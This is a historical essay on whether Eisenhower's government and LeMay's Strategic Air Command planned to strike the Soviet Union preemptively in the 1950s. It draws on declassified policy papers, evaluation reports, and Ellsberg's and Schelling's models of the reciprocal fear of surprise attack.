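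To catch the Soviet bombers on the ground, SAC had to attack before they took off. LeMay doubted that intelligence would ever tell him which aircraft were about to leave which field, so someone would have to decide without that information. In the transcript that Montgomery sent back, LeMay says SAC might launch at any point from a report that the Soviet Union intended to attack to the fall of the first bomb on the United States. He did not know when in that range the launch would come, and said, "I move when I am told."

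This range runs from retaliation, with many Soviet bombers already in the air, through preemption to something hard to distinguish from preventive war. A report of Soviet intentions might arrive weeks or months before any crew loaded a bomb, and Soviet leaders might still change their minds. The earlier SAC struck, the more bombers it would find on the ground, but the less certain anyone could be that the Soviets were going to attack.

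A student asked what would happen to LeMay's plans if the Soviet Union also set out to destroy the enemy air force first. LeMay replied that he could not imagine a complete surprise. If Soviet bombers crossed the American warning line together, they would reach the border targets first and the inland ones a couple of hours later. If they timed their flights to hit everything at once, the earliest would have to cross the line long before any bombs fell. Either way, some American bombers would have time to take off.

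LeMay conceded that the Soviet Union could do the same. In the ideal American attack he had just charted, SAC's bombers crossed the Soviet border from several directions at once and hit the last targets about two hours later. In drills, SAC had cleared half of its force from its bases in that time. So even if SAC struck first and by surprise, some Soviet bombers on airfields deep in the country might escape. LeMay answered that destroying their bases would greatly curtail their operations, but a crew already carrying its bomb on a one-way flight to America would not need its base again.

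### LeMay and preventive war

Trevor Albertson, a former Air Force intelligence officer, used LeMay's papers to write *Winning Armageddon* (2019), a history of LeMay's years at SAC. According to Kenneth Katz's review for Air University Press, the book argues that LeMay opposed preventive war as an offensive act but favoured preemption, which he saw as a defence against an imminent attack. The proper target for preemption was the enemy's air power, not its cities.

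The 1950 conference supports the distinction between preventive and preemptive war. There, LeMay treated July 1952 as a date to be ready by, whereas Kenney treated it as a date to go on the offensive. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Winning Armageddon* (2019), the military historian John Curatola also accepts that LeMay wanted a policy of preemption. He attributes this to the fear that Soviet bombers would catch SAC on the ground, and adds that LeMay "fortunately" failed to change the government's stated policy.

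The 1954 lecture fits Albertson's account less well. LeMay was prepared for an order to attack as soon as intelligence reported that the Soviet Union intended to, a much looser condition than an imminent attack. The claim about cities needs even more qualification. Soviet air power may have been the reason for striking first, but most of SAC's targets were in the destruction category, and LeMay was ready to hit them at the same time. A preemptive attack with the forces and plans of 1954 would have burned a great many cities.

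In July 1955 LeMay wrote to Major General Frank Armstrong, who commanded one of Strategic Air Command's air forces, that he hoped the United Nations would redefine "aggression" so that international law allowed preemption (Strategic Air Command, 1955). He argued that a country should not have to receive the first physical blow before using force, because that blow "can now signal the end of a conflict rather than a beginning". He thought certain enemy actions short of war should justify an attack, at least on the enemy's strategic air power.

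Most of the letter is about bases. Armstrong's command had ninety B-47 jet bombers that could go either to North Africa or to the United States. LeMay thought he would probably lose them in North Africa, where the Soviets could easily attack them. He kept them in the United States, where they were more likely to survive, although he was not sure he could use them effectively from there. A right to strike on warning would have made such choices easier, and LeMay wrote that the new definition might solve many of SAC's current problems.

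He did not list the enemy actions he had in mind. If they were steps such as loading bombs and moving bombers to forward bases, he was asking for a right of preemption. If building the bombers was enough, he was making Orvil Anderson's argument, by which every preventive war is an act of defence. Soviet leaders could have used the same definition. A nervous Soviet general might have thought it was met in September 1953, when 45 of SAC's B-47s flew to Britain in three daily groups to relieve another wing.

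### What a blunting attack could achieve

In 1955 the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG), which assessed weapons and plans for the Joint Chiefs, estimated the effects of the atomic offensives planned for that July. Admiral Radford and others heard the results in the group's *Briefing of WSEG Report No. 12*.

The group expected the destruction task to succeed almost completely. American forces would attack 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities, and about 60 million people would die in the Soviet Union and its allied states. Soviet industry would not recover for at least a year. Yet Soviet forces might fight on for four to seven months with the weapons and supplies they already had, if they could still distribute them. Even this destruction would not stop existing Soviet bombers from taking off in the first few hours.

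The plans for blunting covered 645 airfields in the Soviet Union and its allied states. They left out about 320 emergency airfields. The group expected radioactive fallout to make a quarter of these unusable for a time:

320 × 0.75 = 240

Surviving Soviet bombers would therefore have at least 240 clean airfields to scatter to. The group estimated the Soviet force at 1,530 medium bombers, 3,570 light bombers and 284 atomic weapons. For the weapons, it gave a range of 190 to 426 and assumed a mixture of 60-kiloton and one-megaton bombs. Even if the American attack destroyed 95 percent of the aircraft, which the group called improbable, the survivors could still take 75 weapons to the United States and 85 percent of the rest to American bases overseas and to allied countries, once the Soviet Union had a few bases working again.

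The figures follow if each surviving aircraft carries one weapon, with medium bombers going to America and light bombers to nearer targets. Five percent of the 1,530 medium bombers is about 76 aircraft, which accounts for the 75 weapons. Five percent of the 3,570 light bombers is about 178 aircraft, enough to carry 85 percent of the remaining 209 weapons. Together the survivors could carry about 253 of the 284 weapons, so destroying 95 percent of the aircraft would reduce the number of weapons the Soviet Union could deliver by only about 11 percent.

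The attack achieves so little because the Soviet Union had far more aircraft than bombs. The medium bombers alone outnumbered the bombs by more than five to one. The table repeats the calculation for other survival rates, assuming that every surviving medium bomber carries one bomb.

| Medium bombers surviving | Number | Weapons they could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,530 | 284 |
| 50% | 765 | 284 |
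| 20% | 306 | 284 |
| 10% | 153 | 153 |
| 5% | 76 | 76 |
| 1% | 15 | 15 |

Even if SAC had destroyed four-fifths of the Soviet medium bombers, the rest could have carried just as many weapons. Each bomber destroyed beyond that would have saved a target. To limit a Soviet attack to ten weapons, SAC would have had to destroy more than 99 percent of the force.

These figures are for what the Soviet Union could physically have done, which may be well above what it would have done. The calculation assumes that all 284 weapons stayed intact and that surviving crews could find them, load them and get orders. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group admitted that it could not tell how far the loss of military headquarters would disrupt an attack. American fighters would also have shot down some of the bombers. The rule of thumb in NSC 68 was that 40 to 60 percent of bombs reach their targets, so 75 weapons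 sent to America would mean 30 to 45 explosions there. The stockpile estimate was probably too high as well, but that would not change the figure of 75, which depends on the number of bombers.

The group also favoured the United States by assuming that all the American weapons reached their release points as planned, because the Joint Chiefs had told it not to consider whether the plan was feasible. The group called this the most unrealistic assumption in the study. The group allowed for crashes, losses and gross bombing errors only where they would seriously delay the campaign. In a real attack, Soviet defences would have brought down some American bombers and others would have turned back with mechanical trouble, so more than 240 airfields would have survived.

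The calculation also assumes that the Soviet bombers are still at their airfields. The group called timing vital because the Soviet Union had enough medium bombers to send its entire stockpile to the United States in a single one-way strike. If the bombers left before American bombs landed, SAC could destroy all 645 airfields on its list and still might not materially reduce the Soviet atomic attack.

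Striking first would have helped, but it would not have made the country safe. The group told the Joint Chiefs that, with the current allocation of bombs to airfields, the Soviet Union would still be able to send atomic weapons against the United States and its allies "even if we should strike first". About twice as many bombs would give a high assurance of destroying all known operational and staging bases. Even that larger attack could prevent a Soviet strike only if it came first, and it would not destroy any base that American intelligence had missed.

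The same problem affected retardation. The group gave the allies a better than even chance of winning the air battle in central Europe if the Soviet Union dropped 50 atomic weapons on their airfields. If it dropped 75, they would probably lose, and without control of the air they could not hold on the ground. The light bombers that survived in the 5 percent case could carry 178 weapons. The group therefore advised against assigning more atomic weapons to troop targets if those weapons were needed to win control of the air. Vandenberg's worry about the Soviet army, which in 1950 had seemed to be a reason not to concentrate on bombers, had become a reason to concentrate on them.

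### More bombs for the airfields

Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) ranked winning the "Air Power Battle" first and the systematic destruction of the remaining war industry second. The planners included blunting, retardation and parts of the old destruction task in the air battle because they no longer expected to have time to carry them out in sequence. The study cited an intelligence estimate that predicted 1,802 blunting targets and 938 destruction targets for 1959, whereas most targets had been in the destruction category when LeMay gave his lecture.

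In public, LeMay presented the new priority as a way to keep the peace. He told a House committee that SAC should be so obviously able to win the airpower battle that no enemy would start one (LeMay, 1956, *Strategic Air Command and World Peace*).

The change did little to spare civilians. The planners assigned their most powerful bombs to air targets and wanted them to explode at ground level to crater the runways. A ground burst produces far more local fallout than an explosion in the air. The planners acknowledged that this fallout could reach friendly forces and peoples but held that winning the air battle mattered most. They also counted government control centres as air targets. The National Security Archive (2015), which published the study, notes that the planners explicitly listed "population" as a target in cities including Moscow, Beijing and Warsaw.

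SAC's planners did not count on striking first either. They asked for a 60-megaton bomb, four times as powerful as the largest the United States had tested by 1955, partly so that a force much reduced by a Soviet surprise attack could still do serious damage.

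## What Eisenhower ruled out and what he left open

LeMay had said of a nuclear attack, "I move when I am told." The order would have to come from President Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953. Over the next two years, Eisenhower and his advisers rejected preventive war, both in public and in secret policy papers. They wrote almost nothing about whether the United States would strike first if Soviet bombers seemed about to take off for an attack, and historians still disagree about what Eisenhower would have done.

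### The memorandum of September 1953

A few weeks after the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953, Dulles proposed "a spectacular effort to relax world tensions". Eisenhower answered on 8 September in a memorandum that came closer to an argument for preventive war than anything else in his known papers of that year. The memorandum and Dulles's paper appear side by side in the State Department's *United States National Security Policy*.

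Eisenhower began with what the government should tell the public. Soviet leaders knew how destructive the new weapons were, and if they still refused honest international control, Americans had to assume they were thinking of using them. The United States would therefore have to be ready at every moment to do more damage to the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union could expect to do in return. This would deter an attack, but if the contest went on indefinitely, the cost would drive the country either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". Americans would then have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them "to initiate war at the most propitious moment".

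A war at the most propitious moment is a preventive war, since the attacker picks the date. But Eisenhower's reason for considering one was different from Kenney's. Kenney feared a later war against more Soviet bombs, while Eisenhower feared what a long armed peace would do to the economy and to free government. In the earlier comparison of losses, waiting cost nothing if peace held. Eisenhower in effect added a cost, C, for the waiting itself, so that a government should attack if

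q × L + C > N

If an early war would kill 40 million people and a later one 80 million, fighting the early war would reduce expected deaths only if the chance of the later war exceeded 50 percent. Treating decades of mobilisation as equivalent to 10 million deaths would lower that threshold to 37.5 percent. Eisenhower did not try to estimate C, the harm from mobilisation, and nobody could really have put a number on it.

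Eisenhower's memorandum described what the country might have to consider in circumstances that had not yet arisen, and was not a proposal. Within days he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give nuclear material to a common pool for peaceful use, the idea behind his "Atoms for Peace" speech that December. That summer, while one of his study groups argued for rolling back Soviet power even at a substantial risk of general war, he had already pencilled a note that global war in defence of freedom was "almost contradiction in terms".

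Still, others in the government adopted the pessimistic part of Eisenhower's reasoning. Robert Cutler, his special assistant for national security, thought an offer to Moscow was worth making even if Soviet leaders rejected it, because their refusal would let the United States adopt a better long-term policy. Cutler feared that the existing policy would strain the free world economically until frustration provoked it into war.

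### A cheaper way to wait

NSC 162/2, which Eisenhower approved on 30 October 1953, was partly an attempt to reduce the cost of staying armed for decades. The new strategy, soon known as the New Look, relied on nuclear weapons so that the country could keep smaller and cheaper armies. In a war, the United States would consider nuclear weapons as available for use as other munitions. If the country could afford to stay armed for that long, it had less reason to start a preventive war.

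When the National Security Council approved the paper, it also recorded that the policy did not contemplate "any fixed date for D-Day readiness". The case for an early war had always depended on a date, such as Kenney's July 1952. Forces that prepare for one date also tend to be strongest then, which gives commanders another reason to want the war before their forces weaken.

Eisenhower was less willing to promise that the United States would never use force first. While the Council was revising the paper, the State Department asked for a paragraph ruling out any "aggressive actions involving force" on the territory of the Soviet bloc. Eisenhower sided with the Pentagon and said he would prefer to remove it. The argument was mostly about pushing back Soviet control in Eastern Europe, an aim the final paper largely gave up, rather than about how to respond to warning of an attack. But the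 proposed wording could also have been an obstacle to any American first strike.

### The press conference and the Council meetings of 1954

At a National Security Council meeting in June 1954, Eisenhower asked whether the United States should now get ready to fight the Soviet Union. He added that he had raised this question more than once before and never facetiously.

Seven weeks later, on 11 August, a reporter asked Eisenhower about the growing number of suggestions that the country should fight a preventive war. He said that if the term meant anything, it meant a quick police action to avoid a terrible cataclysm later. Nuclear weapons had made that impossible, he said, because a war that left several cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead was simply a war. He would not listen seriously to anyone who talked about such a thing. Asked whether his objection was only military, he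 said there were moral and political reasons too. The Joint Chiefs' Advance Study Group had suggested something very like preventive war that year, and Eisenhower himself had put a version of the question to the Council in June.

Eisenhower's main argument was about the destruction an early war would cause. It works well against attacking when no enemy strike is imminent in order to avoid a worse war later. It has little force once an enemy is about to bomb American cities, because the cataclysm is then coming whatever the president decides.

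The Council took up the shrinking American lead again on 24 November. According to the National Security Council (1954) record, Radford warned that the Joint Chiefs could guarantee victory in a general war only until the Soviet Union reached a nuclear balance. He expected a showdown by 1959 or 1960 if the United States went on merely reacting to Communist moves.

Dulles asked how anyone could stop the Soviet Union from reaching that balance without going to war. He said that nothing the United States did in Indochina, or even in China, would slow the production of Soviet bombs, so it would have to act against Russia itself to do that. He guessed that the military wanted to tell Moscow to restore freedom to Czechoslovakia by a certain date "or else", and asked whether he was right. Radford said he could answer only in a negative way, then talked about the French in North Africa.

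Eisenhower asked impatiently where and how the country was supposed to become more dynamic, and later said he was tired of abstractions. The Council ended by discussing a study of measures to strengthen the allies and weaken the Soviet bloc before both sides had plenty of nuclear weapons, "at the risk of but without being provocative of war". Radford could accept the reference to risking war, and Dulles could accept the condition that the measures not provoke it.

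At the same meeting, under the heading of continental defence, the Council also sought a clear way to warn the president, the essential parts of the executive branch and the public of an impending attack, with guidance on what each should do next. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA and the secretary's brother, reported that a National Indications Center, headquartered in the Pentagon, would soon start work. The published record contains nothing about what SAC should do with the same warning.

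On 3 December Eisenhower told the Council that the United States was not going to provoke a war. If war came, he said, "the other fellow must have started it", because otherwise the country would not be in a position to use nuclear weapons. This ruled out starting a war when no enemy attack was imminent. It left open whether an enemy who had loaded his bombers had already "started it", and LeMay's view on that might have conflicted with the United Nations Charter.

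### Reading the draft of December 1954

On 13 December, the National Security Council's Planning Board, which prepared papers for the Council, completed a draft of a new basic policy statement, NSC 5440. NSC 5440 predicted that the Soviet Union would develop the ability to strike a crippling blow at the United States within about five years. The Board then had to recommend a response.

In paragraph 25, they answered that they saw no foreseeable way to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear capabilities except by agreement or by "large-scale military action". They judged it unacceptable, both to the United States and to its major allies, for the country to begin such action "for this purpose", meaning to stop Soviet nuclear growth and reduce Soviet armed strength. The paragraph does not cover a president who attacked because Soviet crews were loading bombs, since his purpose would be different.

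Paragraph 35, which is broader, calls on the United States and its allies to "reject the concept of preventive war" and any acts meant to provoke a war. The drafters gave no sign that they meant to rule out preemption too, though the paragraph could be read that way because American officers had often used "preventive war" for both prevention and preemption. Paragraph 25 suggests that the drafters had the long-term balance in mind. They did not write that the United States would never strike first, though they could easily have done so.

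Eisenhower's planners could also have explicitly endorsed preemption, as an earlier government had. In April 1950 Nitze's group rejected preventive war in NSC 68, but in the same discussion advised the country to be ready to strike with its full weight as soon as the Soviet Union attacked and, "if possible, before the Soviet blow is actually delivered". Truman later adopted that paper as policy. NSC 5440 has no similar statement. Eisenhower's planners may have dropped the idea, taken it for granted or preferred not to put it on paper. The draft gives no reason to favour one of these explanations over the others.

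Paragraph 54 of the draft calls for intelligence that would give "maximum prior warning" of aggression, but does not say what the president should do with that warning. Paragraph 31 requires the United States to keep its nuclear bombers safe from a Soviet knockout blow, even a surprise one. The planners saw little reason to expect Soviet leaders to start a general war as long as those leaders doubted that they could destroy the bombers. A country whose bombers were fully safe from such a blow would have much less need to strike on warning.

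The planners did not state what the United States would do on warning of an attack, but they were more explicit about how Soviet leaders might behave in the same position. They thought Moscow was unlikely to start a war deliberately in the next five years. But in paragraph 16 they wrote that the risk of general war would probably not deter Soviet or Chinese leaders from taking military action against Western moves that those leaders considered an imminent threat.

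### The warning in brackets

Part of paragraph 35 is in brackets because only the State Department had proposed it. The agreed sentence forbids acts *intended* to provoke war, which left plenty of room for the greater risks Radford wanted to run, since he did not intend a war. The bracketed text would have widened the rule to cover actions that people would *regard* as provocative, if these would cost the government the public support it needed to use force.

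Its second reason was that if Soviet leaders concluded that the United States was bent on aggressive war, they "may feel that they have no choice" but to start one themselves, at a time of their own choosing. If Soviet intelligence had learned of Project Control's plan for bomber patrols, demands and then a graduated atomic offensive, Soviet leaders might have reasoned, as Kenney did, that war was coming and that it was better to fight it on their own terms. The American effort to exploit superiority would then have caused the war it was meant to make unnecessary.

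The phrase "at their own time" suggests that the State Department was mostly thinking of a preventive Soviet attack. A preemptive attack, launched because the Soviets saw SAC's bombers being loaded with weapons, would be at least as dangerous, because nobody would have time to correct a mistake.

The department's remedy was to make clear, "by word and conduct", that the United States did not intend to provoke war. Showing this by conduct was harder. Only three weeks earlier, Dulles had defended American policy against the charge of weakness by telling the Council that the United States had not been timid about flying over Soviet territory. A Soviet air defence officer tracking one of those aircraft could not tell from its path that Washington had rejected preventive war.

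### From the draft to NSC 5501

The National Security Council discussed the draft on 21 December. According to the summary, Dulles said, "Of course we have ruled out preventive war." He then turned to people who wanted to use American superiority, while it lasted, to change the basic character of the Soviet system, roughly as Sleeper had proposed. Dulles took this to mean overthrowing the Communist governments of China and Eastern Europe, and he thought the attempt would lead to general war. Even if it did not, the Soviet Union would still have its bombs and the United States would have lost its allies. He rejected an ultimatum against further Soviet expansion for the same two reasons.

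The treasury secretary, George Humphrey, agreed that preventive war was "obviously out". He concluded that if the United States was not going to roll back Communism, it should accept a balance of power and withdraw from places it did not mean to defend. Few others in the room liked this conclusion. Wilson, a former head of General Motors, said the country could no more bully the Soviet Union than it could bully the labour unions.

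Eisenhower's reply to Humphrey was odd, because the meeting had just ruled out preventive war. He said that letting South Asia go would mean that the West lost the Middle East as well, and that Humphrey was in effect calling for a situation that would make preventive war necessary. He meant this as a criticism of Humphrey's policy, not as a recommendation of preventive war. Even so, he spoke of preventive war as something that a severe enough loss of position might force on the country, which is close to what he had written in September 1953.

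The Council amended and adopted the paper on 5 January 1955, and Eisenhower approved it two days later as NSC 5501. According to the official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1955-1956* (Condit, 1992), the final version still rejected preventive war as a way to stop Soviet nuclear growth. It also kept the forecast of mutual deterrence, the requirement to protect the bombers from a surprise attack, and the warning that general war might result from a series of moves that neither side had intended to lead to war.

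The military also got some of its wording into the final paper. The drafters had disagreed about whether to keep the Soviet threat within acceptable limits or "ultimately to diminish" it, and the paper adopted the second version, which Defense and the Joint Chiefs had supported. A new sentence called for urgent work on programmes for the period before the Soviet Union had greatly increased its nuclear power. The idea of a closing window thus remained in official policy after the Council had refused to use that window for a war. Condit does not mention the State Department's warning about Soviet fears, so his history does not show whether the Council kept it.

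The Joint Chiefs remained dissatisfied with the paper, which they thought relied too much on persuading Communist governments to change. They wanted those governments to know that aggression would bring countermeasures that threatened their survival. The Chiefs were asking for a harder policy towards Soviet expansion, but not for the Council to say when SAC might strike first.

In a public letter to Wilson on 5 January, Eisenhower wrote that there was no "single critical danger date" for which the country should prepare. The first aim was to deter an attack and "to blunt that attack if it comes", using both retaliatory power and air defence. Fighters could blunt an attack after it had begun, but SAC would have to strike before most of the Soviet bombers took off. Neither the letter nor the policy paper said whether he expected SAC to strike that early.

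The same prohibition lasted through the decade. In a later version of its basic policy, the National Security Council again ruled out preventive war "to reduce Soviet or Chinese Communist military power". As in 1954, the prohibition was limited to war for a stated purpose.

### The diary entry of January 1956

A year after approving NSC 5501, Eisenhower considered the missing case himself. On 23 January 1956 he heard a briefing on a *net evaluation*, an estimate of the damage each side would suffer in a nuclear war once planners had allowed for defences and counterattacks. The evaluation covered a possible war in 1958, and he recorded his reactions afterwards.

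The evaluators had worked through two versions of a Soviet attack. In one, the United States had no warning until Soviet aircraft reached the radar line across northern Canada. In the other, it had a month of strategic warning but did not know exactly when the attack would come. Eisenhower (1956) wrote in *Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower* that in the first version the economy collapsed almost totally, with no real recovery for six months to a year. The attack wiped out the federal government, and the states had to improvise a new one. About 65 percent of the population needed medical care, and most of them had no chance of getting it. The damage to the Soviet Union was about three times as great.

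The month of warning made no significant difference to American losses. Eisenhower believed the United States could reduce them only by launching a surprise attack of its own during that month. He thought this would go against American traditions and would be impossible unless Congress met in highly secret session, declared war, and stayed in session until the attack had begun. He did not believe this could happen.

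So Eisenhower accepted at least part of the military argument for preemption. He may have been too hopeful about what a first strike could achieve, since the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group had told the Joint Chiefs in 1955 that Soviet bombs would still reach the United States and its allies after one. His objections were political and constitutional. He did not write that his government's policy forbade preemption, as he might have if he had thought the rejection of preventive war in NSC 5501 covered it.

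The entry is also about a month of warning, which would give Congress time to meet but little hope of keeping a declaration of war secret. If the warning were only six hours, Congress could not meet, and the president would have to decide alone whether the evidence was good enough. In a real crisis, Eisenhower would most have needed to know whether the attack was coming, but the evaluators had told him to assume that it was.

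### What warning was worth

Eisenhower made these evaluations a permanent procedure in May 1956. The National Security Council's *Report by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* gives their purpose as measuring the direct injury the Soviet Union could do to the continental United States in a general war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for Admiral Radford* (1956) summarises the two cases in the next evaluation, which looked ahead to 1959: "strategic surprise", with no preparation, and "full alert", with twenty days of international tension during which the armed forces could move and reinforce.

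| | Strategic surprise | Full alert |
|---|---|---|
| SAC bombers in the first wave | 642 | 2,051 |
| SAC aircraft lost in combat | 610 | 478 |
| Soviet explosive power on the US and its allies | about 6,600 megatons | about 7,050 megatons |

Warning more than tripled SAC's first wave but did almost nothing to protect the country. Fewer people died after an alert, and the government was more likely to survive, but the damage was otherwise of the same general order. The amount that the Soviet force delivered rose slightly.

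The reason was timing. The Soviet plan had the bombers cross all the American and allied warning lines at the same moment, which the evaluators called H-hour. Under full alert, SAC launched its first aircraft ten minutes after H-hour. By then, the bombers that were going to destroy American cities had been in the air for hours, so a larger American force struck more airfields that were already empty. The evaluators had given SAC twenty days to prepare but had not allowed it to attack during that time.

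The Joint Chiefs of Staff summary includes no third case in which SAC struck on the nineteenth day, though running one was the obvious next step for someone who wanted to preempt. The omission may reflect national policy, or just the subcommittee's instructions to measure what a Soviet attack could do.

The estimates were also changing fast. In the 1955 evaluation, the Soviet Union was judged able to deliver 700 megatons on the United States. The 1956 figure was about 5,000, largely because the evaluators used an estimate of the Soviet stockpile about four times as large. A president who used either figure to decide whether to strike first would have been relying on an estimate that might be quite different a year later.

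### Policy, plan or reserve option

Some historians think that Eisenhower himself intended to preempt. Others regard preemption mainly as SAC's plan, which the president never formally adopted, and still others as an option he kept in reserve.

Trachtenberg makes the strongest case for presidential intention. In *A "Wasting Asset"* he pointed to the September 1953 memorandum and Eisenhower's June 1954 question to the Council, which show that the president took the problem of the closing window seriously. Later, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), he argued that Eisenhower's whole strategy placed a high value on striking before a Soviet attack could get under way. His main evidence is MC 48, the plan NATO adopted in December 1954, which based the defence of Europe on using nuclear weapons at once and destroying Soviet nuclear forces quickly. A commander who waited for the first Soviet bombs might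 have had few forces left to carry out the plan.

This is good evidence of what the strategy needed to work, but weaker evidence of what Eisenhower had decided. Governments often approve plans that would go best if they acted early, and then hesitate when the time comes. The documents from 1953 and June 1954 are also about preventive war, or at least about preparing for war in general, and Eisenhower's thinking aloud about preventive war does not show that he had approved preemption.

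Rosenberg puts more weight on SAC. *The Origins of Overkill* describes a command that chose many of its own targets and escaped close supervision. From 1951 LeMay no longer sent his yearly war plans to the Joint Chiefs for review. The force he built, which gave priority to striking Soviet airfields, was best suited to a massive blow before the Soviet bombers took off. Robert Sprague, who advised the Council on continental defence, later told the journalist Fred Kaplan about a conversation with LeMay in 1957. According to Sprague, LeMay said that he would hit Soviet bombers if he saw them massing, and that this was his policy even if it was not the nation's. Sprague was recalling the conversation more than twenty years later, but if he remembered it correctly, LeMay did not think he was carrying out a presidential decision.

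SAC's independence only partly explains its planning for preemption. Eisenhower knew more about war planning than any other president of the century, and he heard the briefings. He could have ordered LeMay to plan only for retaliation, but as far as the released record shows, he did not.

Campbell Craig argues in *Destroying the Village* (1998) that Eisenhower's main aim was to avoid nuclear war altogether. On his account, Eisenhower insisted that any war with the Soviet Union would become total so that his advisers would look for a way out. Craig's evidence comes mostly from the second half of the decade, when Eisenhower resisted plans for limited war and sought a compromise over Berlin. The horror in the diary entry fits this view well. But a president who does everything possible to avoid war can still want to strike first if he becomes certain that he has failed to prevent it.

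Ira Chernus, a scholar of religion who has studied Eisenhower's language, agrees with the usual view that Eisenhower rejected preventive war. He also sees the New Look's nuclear threats as both preparations to fight and a way to frighten Moscow. His most useful evidence on preemption is the paragraph that Eisenhower wanted removed from NSC 162/2. Chernus interprets Eisenhower's wish to remove it as an explicit choice to keep the option of initiating force.

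The third reading seems to me too strong if it means that Eisenhower had worked out when he would use the option.

The papers show only that Eisenhower declined to forbid preemption. He limited the ban on preventive war to a particular purpose, let SAC prepare for an early launch, and privately doubted that the country could ever strike first on a month's warning. This kept preemption loosely in reserve and left the hardest decision, whether to strike first, until a crisis.

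The most valuable documents for settling more of the dispute would be the sections of SAC's war plans for 1954 to 1956 that set out the conditions for launching, together with any comments by the Joint Chiefs or the president. If Eisenhower approved a plan that listed strategic warning as grounds for attack, Trachtenberg is right about policy as well as logic. Notes of Eisenhower's private talks with Radford, LeMay and Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, could also show that he accepted such grounds, though less formally.

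The National Security Council's *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, the 1956 successor to NSC 5501, left the use of nuclear weapons to the president and let him decide what authority to give commanders in advance. The released instructions that followed from Eisenhower's 1957 authorisation deal mainly with defence and retaliation once an attack has begun, which counts against the idea that he gave SAC's generals broad authority to preempt. The instructions do not show what he would have ordered if a general had reported that Soviet crews were loading their bombs.

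## How plans to strike on warning made a crisis more dangerous

Suppose that a general had told Eisenhower one night that Soviet crews were loading their bombs. If the United States attacked at once, it would suffer whatever the surviving Soviet bombers could do. If it waited, it would suffer the full Soviet blow if the report was right and nothing if the report was wrong. A president who wanted only to keep expected American losses low should have attacked if

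p > F/S

where p is the chance that the enemy is about to strike, F is the loss in a war one starts, and S is the loss if struck first. With invented losses of 40 million deaths for F and 80 million for S, the threshold is 50 percent.

This is similar to the condition for preventive war, but the probability involved can change much faster. Kenney's estimate of the chance of an eventual war was a guess about the next several years and would hardly have changed from week to week. But the chance that Soviet bombers were about to take off could rise from 1 percent in the morning to 60 percent by midnight after a single convincing report. Within hours, a government that planned to preempt could therefore have a new reason to start a war, even if the nuclear balance had not changed.

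Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, called this threshold the "critical risk". Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, put it in a more general form:

critical risk = (value of peace − value of striking first) / (value of peace − value of being struck first)

If peace brings no losses, this reduces to F/S. But Ellsberg pointed out that peace can come to look worse, for example after a defeat in a limited war, the loss of allies or an uprising at home. If a crisis made peace seem as bad as 20 million deaths, the threshold in the example would fall from 50 percent to 20/60, or 33 percent. A government losing a crisis therefore needs less evidence of an attack before striking first makes sense.

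### Better strikes and weaker evidence

The threshold also depends on how well a first strike would work. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's figures for 1955 allow a rough estimate, assuming that American losses would be proportional to how many of the 284 bombs in the stockpile the remaining Soviet medium bombers could carry.

| Soviet medium bombers destroyed | Weapons the rest could carry | Chance of attack above which striking first pays |
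|---|---|---|
| 80% | 284 | None is high enough |
| 90% | 153 | 54% |
| 95% | 76 | 27% |
| 99% | 15 | 5% |

By this measure, as SAC got better at blunting, it made sense to attack on weaker evidence. Since the group doubted that SAC could destroy 95 percent, SAC probably had less to gain from preemption in 1955 than LeMay believed. The measure is crude, though, partly because it leaves out the bombers SAC might have lost by waiting.

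Vulnerable forces can make both sides more willing to strike first. Ellsberg gave the example of a proposal to put fixed, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. They would add little to American retaliation, because a well-planned Soviet attack would destroy most of them first, but they would add a good deal to an American first strike. Soviet leaders would therefore have more reason to expect such a strike and would lose more by waiting for it. SAC's bombers in Britain and North Africa, whose vulnerability RAND had studied, had the same drawback.

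### How fear could feed on itself

An enemy may be more likely to strike if he thinks you are likely to. In a RAND paper called *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether this could lead two governments into a war that neither wanted, and tried to build a model in which it happened to rational players. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

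Schelling's first result was that fully rational players do not gradually frighten each other into war. In his example, each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks by surprise gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. If each side also has a known 20 percent chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or accident, holding back is worth 0.64 to each on average and attacking is worth 0.4. Both therefore hold back, and each can see that the other has good reason to.

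Once the chance that one side will attack without good reason passes 50 percent, the other side does better by striking. The first side knows this and strikes too, so war becomes certain. Below 50 percent, one side's fear that the other is afraid of an attack does not change the chance of war.

Schelling also found that the ability to surprise an enemy can hurt the side that has it. If one player has a 60 percent chance of attacking without good reason and the other has a 20 percent chance, the steadier player will strike first and both will get a payoff of 0. If the steadier player could not surprise the other, it would do better to wait, and both would avoid a deliberate war.

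These results assume that both sides know the chances exactly and always choose the best strategy. Schelling got the gradual build-up he was looking for when he dropped those assumptions. For example, two frightened men with guns may each become more likely to shoot as the other grows more nervous. Something similar can happen in a committee whose members need different amounts of evidence before they will vote to attack, if the vote depends partly on which members attend.

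Schelling's most useful case for nuclear strategy was a government that depends on a warning system. The system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and at any given cost, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will act on weaker evidence, even though most alarms about such a rare event are false. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival has more to fear and may lower its own standard of evidence. Schelling, who had trained in Keynesian economics, called this process a "multiplier". The danger can level off at a higher point or keep growing, depending on how strongly each side reacts.

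A toy model, much simpler than Schelling's, shows how much the strength of the reaction matters. Suppose two identical rivals each have a probability p of attacking, and

p = a + b × p

Here a is the chance that a country attacks for reasons other than fear of its rival, and b is how much each point of danger from the rival adds to the country's own chance of attacking. The solution is p = a/(1 − b).

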